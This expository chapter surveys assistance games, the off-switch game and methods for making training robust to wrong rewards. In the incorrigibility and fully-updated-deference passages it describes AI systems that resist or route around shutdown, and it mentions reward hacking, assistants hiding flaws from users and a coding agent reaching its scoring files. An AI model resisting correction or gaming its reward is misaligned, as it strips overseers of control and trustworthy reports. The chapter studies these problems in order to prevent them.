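The Lavaland robot can respond to its uncertainty only by being careful. If it could learn more from Alice while working, its uncertainty would also give it a reason to watch her, ask her questions and wait for her. *Assistance games* model this situation.

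*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines such a game as a decision process with two players, a human H and a robot R. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. They try to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

where aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are their actions at time t. The robot starts with a probability for each θ and revises it as the human acts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind this design: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

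A robot trained with RLHF earns a better rating if it turns a fern's withered side away from its owner. Doing so gains it nothing in an assistance game, because the shared reward depends on the fern's actual condition.

The human can also act to teach the robot. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games, which also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human's best strategy included teaching, and the robot earned more reward when it interpreted her actions as teaching.

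When a person isn't trying to teach a robot her goal, some of her actions are ambiguous however sensibly she behaves. Suppose an owner who wants her ferns watered always starts by filling a can, while one who wants the floor mopped is equally likely to fill the can or fetch the mop. A robot that starts with even odds and sees her fill the can should assign probability 2/3 to her wanting the ferns watered. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that the robot's confidence is limited in this way whenever the best actions for one goal are all among the best actions for another. If an owner who wanted the floor mopped always fetched the mop to make her goal clear, the robot could be certain that an owner filling the can wanted her ferns watered.

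### Why an uncertain robot keeps its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-step assistance game to study when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

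A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

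| Robot's choice | Result if U = +10 | Result if U = −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The human's decision is valuable because it gives the robot information about U. If lightning pressed the switch instead, waiting would be worth some fraction of −2, and the robot would have no reason to wait.

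The robot's motive to wait shrinks as it grows more confident. If it gives +10 a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so waiting gains only 0.2. If it is certain, waiting gains nothing. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) likewise conclude that, when the person has limited rationality, a robot won't leave its switch alone unless it is uncertain about what the person wants.

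### People who press the wrong button

The inequality assumes that the human never errs. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. For the first robot, waiting is then worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching itself off if e is less than 43 percent. For the confident robot, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, and acting at once is better if e is more than about 2 percent.

Sometimes ignoring the human is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting is

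Δ = σ² × E[dp/dU] − |μ| × P(override)

where p is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The derivative measures how strongly her decision responds to U, and P(override) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deference therefore requires a person whose choices track her interests and a robot with enough doubt. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and this model of human error, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

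In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of options. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a long series of orders. It compares a robot that obeys every order with one that infers the person's preferences from her orders and acts on those. If the second robot's model is right, it does at least as well on average as the first, and better if the person sometimes errs. But it also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best.

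### Robots with the wrong model

These results depend on the robot's model of the human, which is bound to be wrong somewhere. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that choose among ten actions. Robots that left out features the person cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes earned less reward than they would have by always obeying. Robots that included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did well in the long run. Designers who aren't sure which features matter should therefore include extra ones rather than risk leaving out something important.

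Milli and colleagues also suggest a way to test the robot's model. A robot that infers preferences by maximum likelihood, picking those that make the orders so far most probable, should nearly always agree with a person's first order. They therefore have the robot obey for ten rounds and check, for each order, whether its model would have led it to do the same thing given that order alone. If the model often fails this check, the robot stays obedient. In their simulations, robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

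*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make an off switch ineffective. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human says about θ. In half of those cases, the real result is −50. These cases are 5 percent of the total and lower the average by 2.5. The other 95 percent can add at most 1.9, so the human would do better without the robot.

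Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore changes nothing, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is better for either value of θ. If designers instead hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys. This earns 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.9. The fix fails if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the switch. Rewarding the robot for being off doesn't solve this either, because a large enough reward makes even a working robot shut down.

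Carey also finds a gap in the obedience test. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and always carries out the bad one, its predictions look perfect and it passes. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. Uncertainty about θ protects people only from errors the designers represented as uncertainty, which is also why a Bayesian agent can stay permanently in a room where the reward is corrupt.

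### Deference that fades

A robot that can investigate may not need to defer to a human. In the example above, suppose the robot could block the switch, find out U on its own and then decide. This is worth 6, the same as deferring to a human who never errs. If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth only 4.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give a robot a motive not to defer.

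Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI whose designers got its learning rule badly wrong. The AI's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it is uncertain about the colour, it has a reason to consult people, but once it learns that they like red, it has no reason to let them stop it. It may resist being stopped before then, because it can foresee that it will learn the colour.

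Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre that promotes assistance games, replied to Astral Codex Ten that the AI would let people switch it off because it would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually. He also argued that a procedure for learning human values is real progress even if it doesn't supply the values themselves, just as a square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the digits. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than a full list of human preferences. But he replied that an AI whose rule learns the wrong thing has no more reason to accept shutdown than an AI with a fixed wrong goal.

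Defenders of assistance games can answer that an AI which gives the true reward some probability, and learns correctly, will stop deferring only when it no longer needs correction. Fading deference would then be harmful only if the AI's model of people is wrong, which is Carey's objection again. That seems right, but people most need to be able to shut the AI down when its model is wrong. Reward uncertainty can make a system safer while it still has a lot to learn, which may be a long time, but it can't replace a shutdown mechanism that works when the learning has gone wrong.

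Even with a correct model of people, whoever writes the learning rule has to decide which of people's wishes count. People want different things at different times, and they can want something without wanting its consequences.

### From Minecraft to language models

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The person and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

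Standard reinforcement learning mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts the blueprint, another predicts the person's next action, and a search program uses both predictions to plan. It trained with a simulated person that combined planning and imitation of five real players.

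With that simulated person, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed one misplaced block, the assistant often removed similar ones. The assistant was not a language model, and Laidlaw and colleagues left applying the method to language models to future work.

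*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to large language models without training them. Its method, REVOIR, has a model list several guesses at what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, revises the weights, and estimates how much better its next action would be. The decision to ask uses the same calculation as the off-switch problem, with a question in place of the switch. The model asks only if the expected value after asking, minus the burden on the user, exceeds the value of acting now.

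On simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who avoids dairy, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences when it used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test with a smaller Llama model, REVOIR asked for less clarification when users could correct its answers afterwards, while the other methods asked for more. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned.

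REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and all its users were simulated. It also relies on the language model's estimate of how well an action would satisfy each guess, so it can still be confidently wrong if the model predicts people's preferences badly. Neither this experiment nor the Minecraft one tested whether an agent would leave its off switch alone.

Training is moving in the same direction, though at a smaller scale. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a language model plays a user with a hidden goal taken from a real conversation. The assistant receives only the messages, and a judge with access to the goal provides the reward. This is close to the method Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed. Because the judge can check against the goal, fooling the simulated user should not be enough to earn a high reward.

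*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant in a similar way, but also tried using the simulated user's own assessment of each reply as the reward. This worked better than an external judge and took much less computation. However, it again rewards the assistant for what a user believes about its work, so the assistant can earn more reward by hiding flaws.

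## Objectives that tolerate a wrong reward

An agent that treats its reward as evidence of what its designers want still has to act before that evidence is conclusive. Several reward functions may fit everything it has seen, and the best policy under one can be terrible under another. A *robust objective* is a training goal chosen to produce a policy that does acceptably well under many of the reward functions that could be the true one. Some compare policies across an explicit set of reward functions. Others limit how hard the agent optimises, or how far it moves from a policy that people already trust.

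### Expected value, worst case and regret

Suppose designers have three policies and two hypotheses about the true reward. They give hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.9 and hypothesis 2 a probability of 0.1.

| Policy | Return under hypothesis 1 | Return under hypothesis 2 | Expected return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | 23 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 4.7 | 2 | 5 |
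| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Policy A has the highest expected value, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The *maximin* rule selects the policy with the highest worst-case return, regardless of the probabilities, which is C. *Minimax regret* selects the policy whose largest shortfall from the best return under the same hypothesis is smallest. The best return is 10 under hypothesis 1 and 3 under hypothesis 2, so B falls short by 5 and 1. A falls short by 23 under hypothesis 2, and C by 7 under hypothesis 1, so minimax regret selects B.

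Maximizing expected value requires reasonably accurate probabilities. Policy A has the highest expected value only while hypothesis 2 has a probability below about 19 percent, so designers who can't say whether it is 10 or 25 percent don't know which policy to choose. Maximin avoids this problem because it doesn't use probabilities, but it can give up more reward than it gains. It chooses policy C, which scores 2 points less than B under hypothesis 1, which is probably true, and 1 point more under hypothesis 2.

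Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to agents that act over many steps. If 𝓡 is the set of reward functions that might be true, the agent looks for the policy π that achieves

min_π max_{R∈𝓡} [max_{π′} J(π′, R) − J(π, R)]

If the chosen policy's maximum regret is 5, no other policy can beat it by more than 5, whichever reward function in the set is true. Minimax regret also ignores disasters that the agent can't prevent. When the worst case is a hypothesis under which every policy returns −100, maximin scores all policies equally, but every policy has zero regret under that hypothesis.

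Minimax regret has an odd feature. Add a policy D that returns −50 under hypothesis 1 and 10 under hypothesis 2. Nobody would choose D, but it raises the best return under hypothesis 2 to 10. B's largest regret becomes 8, C's stays at 7, and the rule now favours C. (Leonard Savage, who first suggested the criterion, did not endorse it.)

Minimax regret is also hard to compute. An agent can't work backwards one step at a time, as in an ordinary decision process, because that would let the imagined adversary change the reward function at every step. Regan and Boutilier instead find the best policy against a short list of reward functions, search for the reward function that gives that policy the most regret, add it to the list and repeat. The search needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so exact answers are feasible only for small problems. An approximation kept the average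 error well under 10 percent.

### Questions worth asking

Regret can also be used to choose which uncertainties to resolve. Regan and Boutilier's program starts with an upper and lower limit for each reward and asks the user questions such as "Is this reward at least 5?" It asks about rewards that have a wide range and that the current policy, or the strongest alternative, would collect often.

On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a policy and proved it optimal after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. Most of the rewards were still uncertain at the end, and their possible ranges added up to 68 percent of the original width. In a larger problem about dividing computing resources between servers, the questions covered only 12 percent of the 900 combinations of state and action, compared with 68 percent for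 the same strategy built on maximin. The maximin policies also had much higher true regret.

The simulated users always answered correctly, and the true reward always lay within the starting limits. Real designers may set limits that exclude it.

### Quantilisation

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, reduces the damage from a false reward by having the agent choose at random among good options instead of taking the top one. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. A house robot of this kind would find many ways to get a high reward, including the faulty shower.

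If at most q of the |S| states are corrupt, and the designers set δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), the agent's long-run worst-case regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

In an environment with 10,000 states, of which at most 10 (0.1 percent) are corrupt, δ is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common, so that at least a share 1 − δ of the states, here 316, are worth more than δ. If 10 corrupt states falsely appear among them, the agent lands on a corrupt one at most about 3 percent of the time. Otherwise it earns at least 0.968, so its average reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06. The reward maximiser and the Bayesian agent described earlier can both have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

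The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads. The bound is 0.19 with 1 percent of states corrupt and 0.53 with 10 percent. In the house with ten rooms and two false readings, the bound is 0.69, which is a weak guarantee.

The outcome depends on whether the agent randomises over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to a corrupt one that shows a slightly higher reward. An agent that often acts at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it goes to the good one half the time.

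Everitt and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid where goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9 and empty tiles gave 0.1. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each. Softmax, a standard method, picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated returns.

| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
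| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agents' results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39, because each agent settles permanently on one tile. The averages imply that 15 to 26 percent of the runs ended on the corrupt tile. No tile on the grid has a reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds select the same tiles, and the differences between their results are presumably due to chance.

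These results assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, that few states are corrupt, and that many are good. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that agents in practical tasks usually can't stay in a state of their choice. The need for many good states is probably the more serious limit. In a game like NetHack, where wins are extremely rare, a random choice among high-scoring outcomes would mostly select ways of raising the score without winning.

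A trusted policy can replace the list of states. If an agent picks at random from the best tenth of what that policy would do, no action is more than ten times as likely as it is under the policy itself. A disaster that the trusted policy causes once in 100,000 attempts then happens at most once in 10,000.

### Pessimism over several reward models

Designers who have no list of hypotheses can make one by training several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed, and combined their scores in three ways:

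- the average
- the minimum
- the average minus λ times the variance, which measures how much the models disagree

Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 2, while a second answer gets 7 from one model and 1 from the other four. The second answer has the higher average, at 2.2. But its minimum is only 1, and with λ = 0.5 its score after the penalty for disagreement is 2.2 − 0.5 × 5.76 = −0.68. Both cautious rules therefore prefer the first answer. (The *k*-of-*N* method that made the watering robot wary of unknown plants lies between the average and the minimum.)

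Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues ran experiments in which a large "gold" reward model served as the true reward. In some runs, they also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. When a program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. The gold score never fell with either cautious rule, but it fell with the plain average when the labels were noisy.

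Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the decline but removed it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing the decline required a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance. In these experiments, the cautious rules therefore let the policy move further from its starting point.

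Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores helps only if at least one model doesn't overrate the bad answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often this condition fails. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points.

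The reward models disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation selects. When picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs made different choices more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so an ensemble built from one pretrained model has less variety than its size suggests. Ensembles from five pretraining runs did better, though both kinds beat a single reward model.

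Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. All the reward models in each ensemble had learned the same mistake from the same human comparisons, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

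Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the ensemble's minimum reward worked worse than using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues got good results with the minimum. The two experiments used different models, tasks and labels, so neither is enough to determine which rule is best. Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from one pretrained model and took labels from a gold model that was right by definition, so their results provide little evidence about errors that human raters share.

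In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that training on a large enough ensemble of reward models comes arbitrarily close to training on the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero, but that reward hacking persists at any ensemble size if the models share an error. They also prove that the gap between training on the reward models and training on the true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the penalty's strength. If a reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the best policy under a penalty of strength 1 favours that answer 2.7 times as much as it should, relative to correctly scored ones. At a strength of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

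Five reward models also take five times as much computation as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single model with three output layers matched the gold score of three separate models. Those output layers share everything beneath them, so they may be especially likely to share errors. The experiment did not test whether they do.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

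Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The agent scores each action as

μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average estimated return, σ_m is the disagreement between five such estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement between human raters. In the experiments, λ was 2 and α and β were both 0.5, so the agent divided μ by 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action with an average estimated return of 10 scores 10 if both disagreements are zero, but only 2 if they add up to 4.

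The formula has a flaw when returns are negative. An action with an estimated return of −10 would score −2 in the same case, so uncertainty would make a harmful action look better. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive μ.

On a ten-by-ten grid, agents saw a reward of 4 at the traps and 10 at the real goal. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a drop of 93.6 percent. Several existing methods for cautious learning made no difference. One of them penalises unfamiliar actions, which couldn't help much once thousands of visits had made the traps familiar.

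Besides avoiding traps, the agent had to reach the goal, which it can't have done reliably. Its average observed reward was 1.23 per episode, against about 166 for the standard agent. Most of that drop is the intended result of avoiding false rewards, but with a penalty of 0.1 per step and at most 80 steps, an agent that reached the goal every time would have averaged at least 2. On a smaller grid, the true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, which is what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps without finding the goal. Singha gives the gap between observed and true return there as 3.2, but the reported figures of 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1.

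The raters were also simulated, and Singha designed one of them to give especially erratic scores at the traps, which in effect warned the agent at each one. A version without the raters still cut trap visits on the smaller grid from 16.2 to 4, so the disagreement between return estimates accounts for some of the reduction. The method takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary agent. The experiment is best read as showing that an agent can use disagreement if disagreement marks the false rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement often won't mark them.

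### Staying near a trusted policy

A proxy usually looks sensible because it works for ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking, given earlier, on this observation. In the paper, a proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy is r > 0. The two rewards can differ without limit in states that the reference policy never visits.

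One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. With human-like driving, higher average speeds accompany shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

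The definition leads to a guarantee. Let P be the new policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, and G its gain in true return, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the states and actions that the new policy visits have moved from those of the reference policy. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

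(new frequency / reference frequency) − 1

Suppose the correlation r is 0.8, the proxy gain P is 1 and the divergence χ² is 1.56. The true gain is then at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.25)/0.8, or about 0.31. If further training raises P to 1.2 and χ² to 4, the guaranteed gain falls to zero. Designers can therefore train the agent to maximise proxy return minus a multiple of √χ², which should be larger when the correlation is weaker.

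This differs from the usual language-model penalty in two respects. First, it uses χ² instead of KL divergence. Suppose a policy always takes an action that the reference policy takes once in a thousand times. If the reference policy took that action once in a million times instead, the KL divergence would double, but χ² would rise from 999 to almost a million. The χ² penalty is therefore much larger for behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows, including the rare, hugely overrated answers that a KL penalty fails to prevent when reward errors have heavy tails.

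The other difference is that the penalty applies to the states the agent visits, not just to its action probabilities. Suppose a robot gets locked out if it goes through the front door. Its reference policy goes through the door on one step in 1,000, and its trained policy does so on one step in 50. The action probabilities differ by less than two percentage points, but after 100 steps the robot is locked out about 10 percent of the time under the reference policy and about 87 percent under the trained policy.

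Laidlaw and colleagues found the same effect in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy included the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's action probabilities, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails, in general, to guarantee an improvement.

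χ² is estimated by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs in each of four environments, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. In the tomato environment, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all its tomatoes appear watered.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
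|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty on states and actions beat the KL penalty on actions in all four tests. In traffic and glucose, it closed about 85 percent of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, it closed only about 11 percent. A fifth test, on a chatbot, compared only the two kinds of divergence. The χ² penalty scored 16.94, slightly higher than the KL penalty at 16.81, and the reference policy scored 16.37.

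These are best-case results for every method, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest *true* reward, which designers can't see in practice.

### The worst reward that still fits

Liu and colleagues start from the same definition but have the agent plan explicitly for the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. An imagined adversary chooses that reward function after seeing the policy. Liu and colleagues solve the adversary's problem exactly, which leaves the agent with one quantity to maximise:

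rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The new bound subtracts P² inside the square root. Part of the change in the agent's behaviour is just a move towards higher proxy reward, and the subtraction avoids penalising that part twice. With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1.56, the guaranteed true gain is 0.35, compared with 0.31 from the earlier bound. The new bound is never lower than the earlier one, but both reach zero when P falls to √(1 − r²) times √χ². This condition has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, but uses a correlation instead of an angle.

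The correlation does not constrain the reward in states that the reference policy never visits, so the adversary can make the reward there arbitrarily low. In theory the agent should never visit such states, but Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the earlier method sometimes did, because the network that estimates χ² had not trained for long enough. Training the network longer reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return even without the new formula.

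The new method had the best worst-case returns in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and chatbot environments, and its true returns were competitive with the earlier method's. The first result is unsurprising because the method maximises worst-case return. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several levels of correlation in the traffic and pandemic simulators. Over a wide range of correlations, the new policies' returns were higher on average and varied less. In the chatbot test, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy.

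A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking. This rules out implausible reward functions, which makes the agent less cautious. The method also produces a list of weights that shows designers which features the policy is most vulnerable to. Its advantage shrank when the test rewards depended on features that were missing from training.

### What caution costs

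The main objection to all these methods is that protecting against a wrong reward sacrifices some return when the reward is right. In the table of three policies, choosing C over A gives up 4 points of expected return if the probabilities are correct. That may be worthwhile if a return of −20 means a wrecked house, but not if it means an unwatered plant. The returns should already reflect how bad each outcome is, but designers who distrust their reward function have reason to distrust its scale too.

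Caution can also block good ideas along with exploits, because both can be high-scoring behaviour that is rare among people. A penalty for departing from human play might well have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling in its lagoon, since human players race and few would circle there for long. A penalty that strict might also have stopped AlphaGo from playing the unusual move that helped it beat Lee Sedol.

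The experiments suggest that the performance lost to caution varies a great deal. Coste and colleagues found no measurable loss from an ensemble with a small penalty. Singha's agent seems to have given up much of its task. In the pandemic simulator, the agent kept most of the reference policy's shortcomings. Asking questions, as in Regan and Boutilier's method, reduces the loss by removing the uncertainty that makes caution necessary, but it requires someone who can answer.

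The objection is also that each method relies on something the designers must already trust. Minimax regret and inverse reward design both need a set of reward functions that includes the true one. Quantilisation needs false rewards to be rare among high ones. An ensemble needs models that make different mistakes. The penalty methods need a reference policy and a value for r. A policy that learned from a broken probe would be a poor reference, since staying close to it would preserve the flooding.

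Designers can't compute r without the true reward, but they could estimate it by carefully evaluating a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Overestimating r is dangerous. In the earlier example, if designers believe that r is 0.8 but it is really 0.5, the guaranteed gain of 0.35 becomes a possible loss of 0.15. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. Their choices ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

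This dependence limits the methods, but they are still useful. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards shows that some assumption is unavoidable, and an agent that simply maximises its proxy assumes that the proxy is right everywhere. The assumption that it is right for ordinary behaviour is much weaker, and designers can check it.

### What developers use

Language-model developers rely mainly on the simplest of these methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues name reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence and best-of-n sampling as the most common approaches. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the standard version of KL-limited reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores only the finished answer, while the KL penalty, where developers still use one, applies to every token.

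Best-of-n is closely related to quantilisation. The chance that a particular answer appears among n samples is at most n times its chance of appearing in one, so best-of-16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence, for one safety task and one summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to this limit on both, while GRPO and two other common training algorithms fell well short. However, best-of-n requires the model to write n answers to every prompt for as long as it is in use.

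Minimax regret, quantilisation in its original form and max-min training remain mostly research methods. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising states rather than actions makes no difference, because the answer doesn't lead to a further state. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this to change once developers trained language models over long conversations and with tools, and such training is now routine. A coding agent can issue a series of commands that each look ordinary and still end up somewhere the reference model almost never goes, such as in the files that score its work. A penalty on the probability of each command may stay small throughout.
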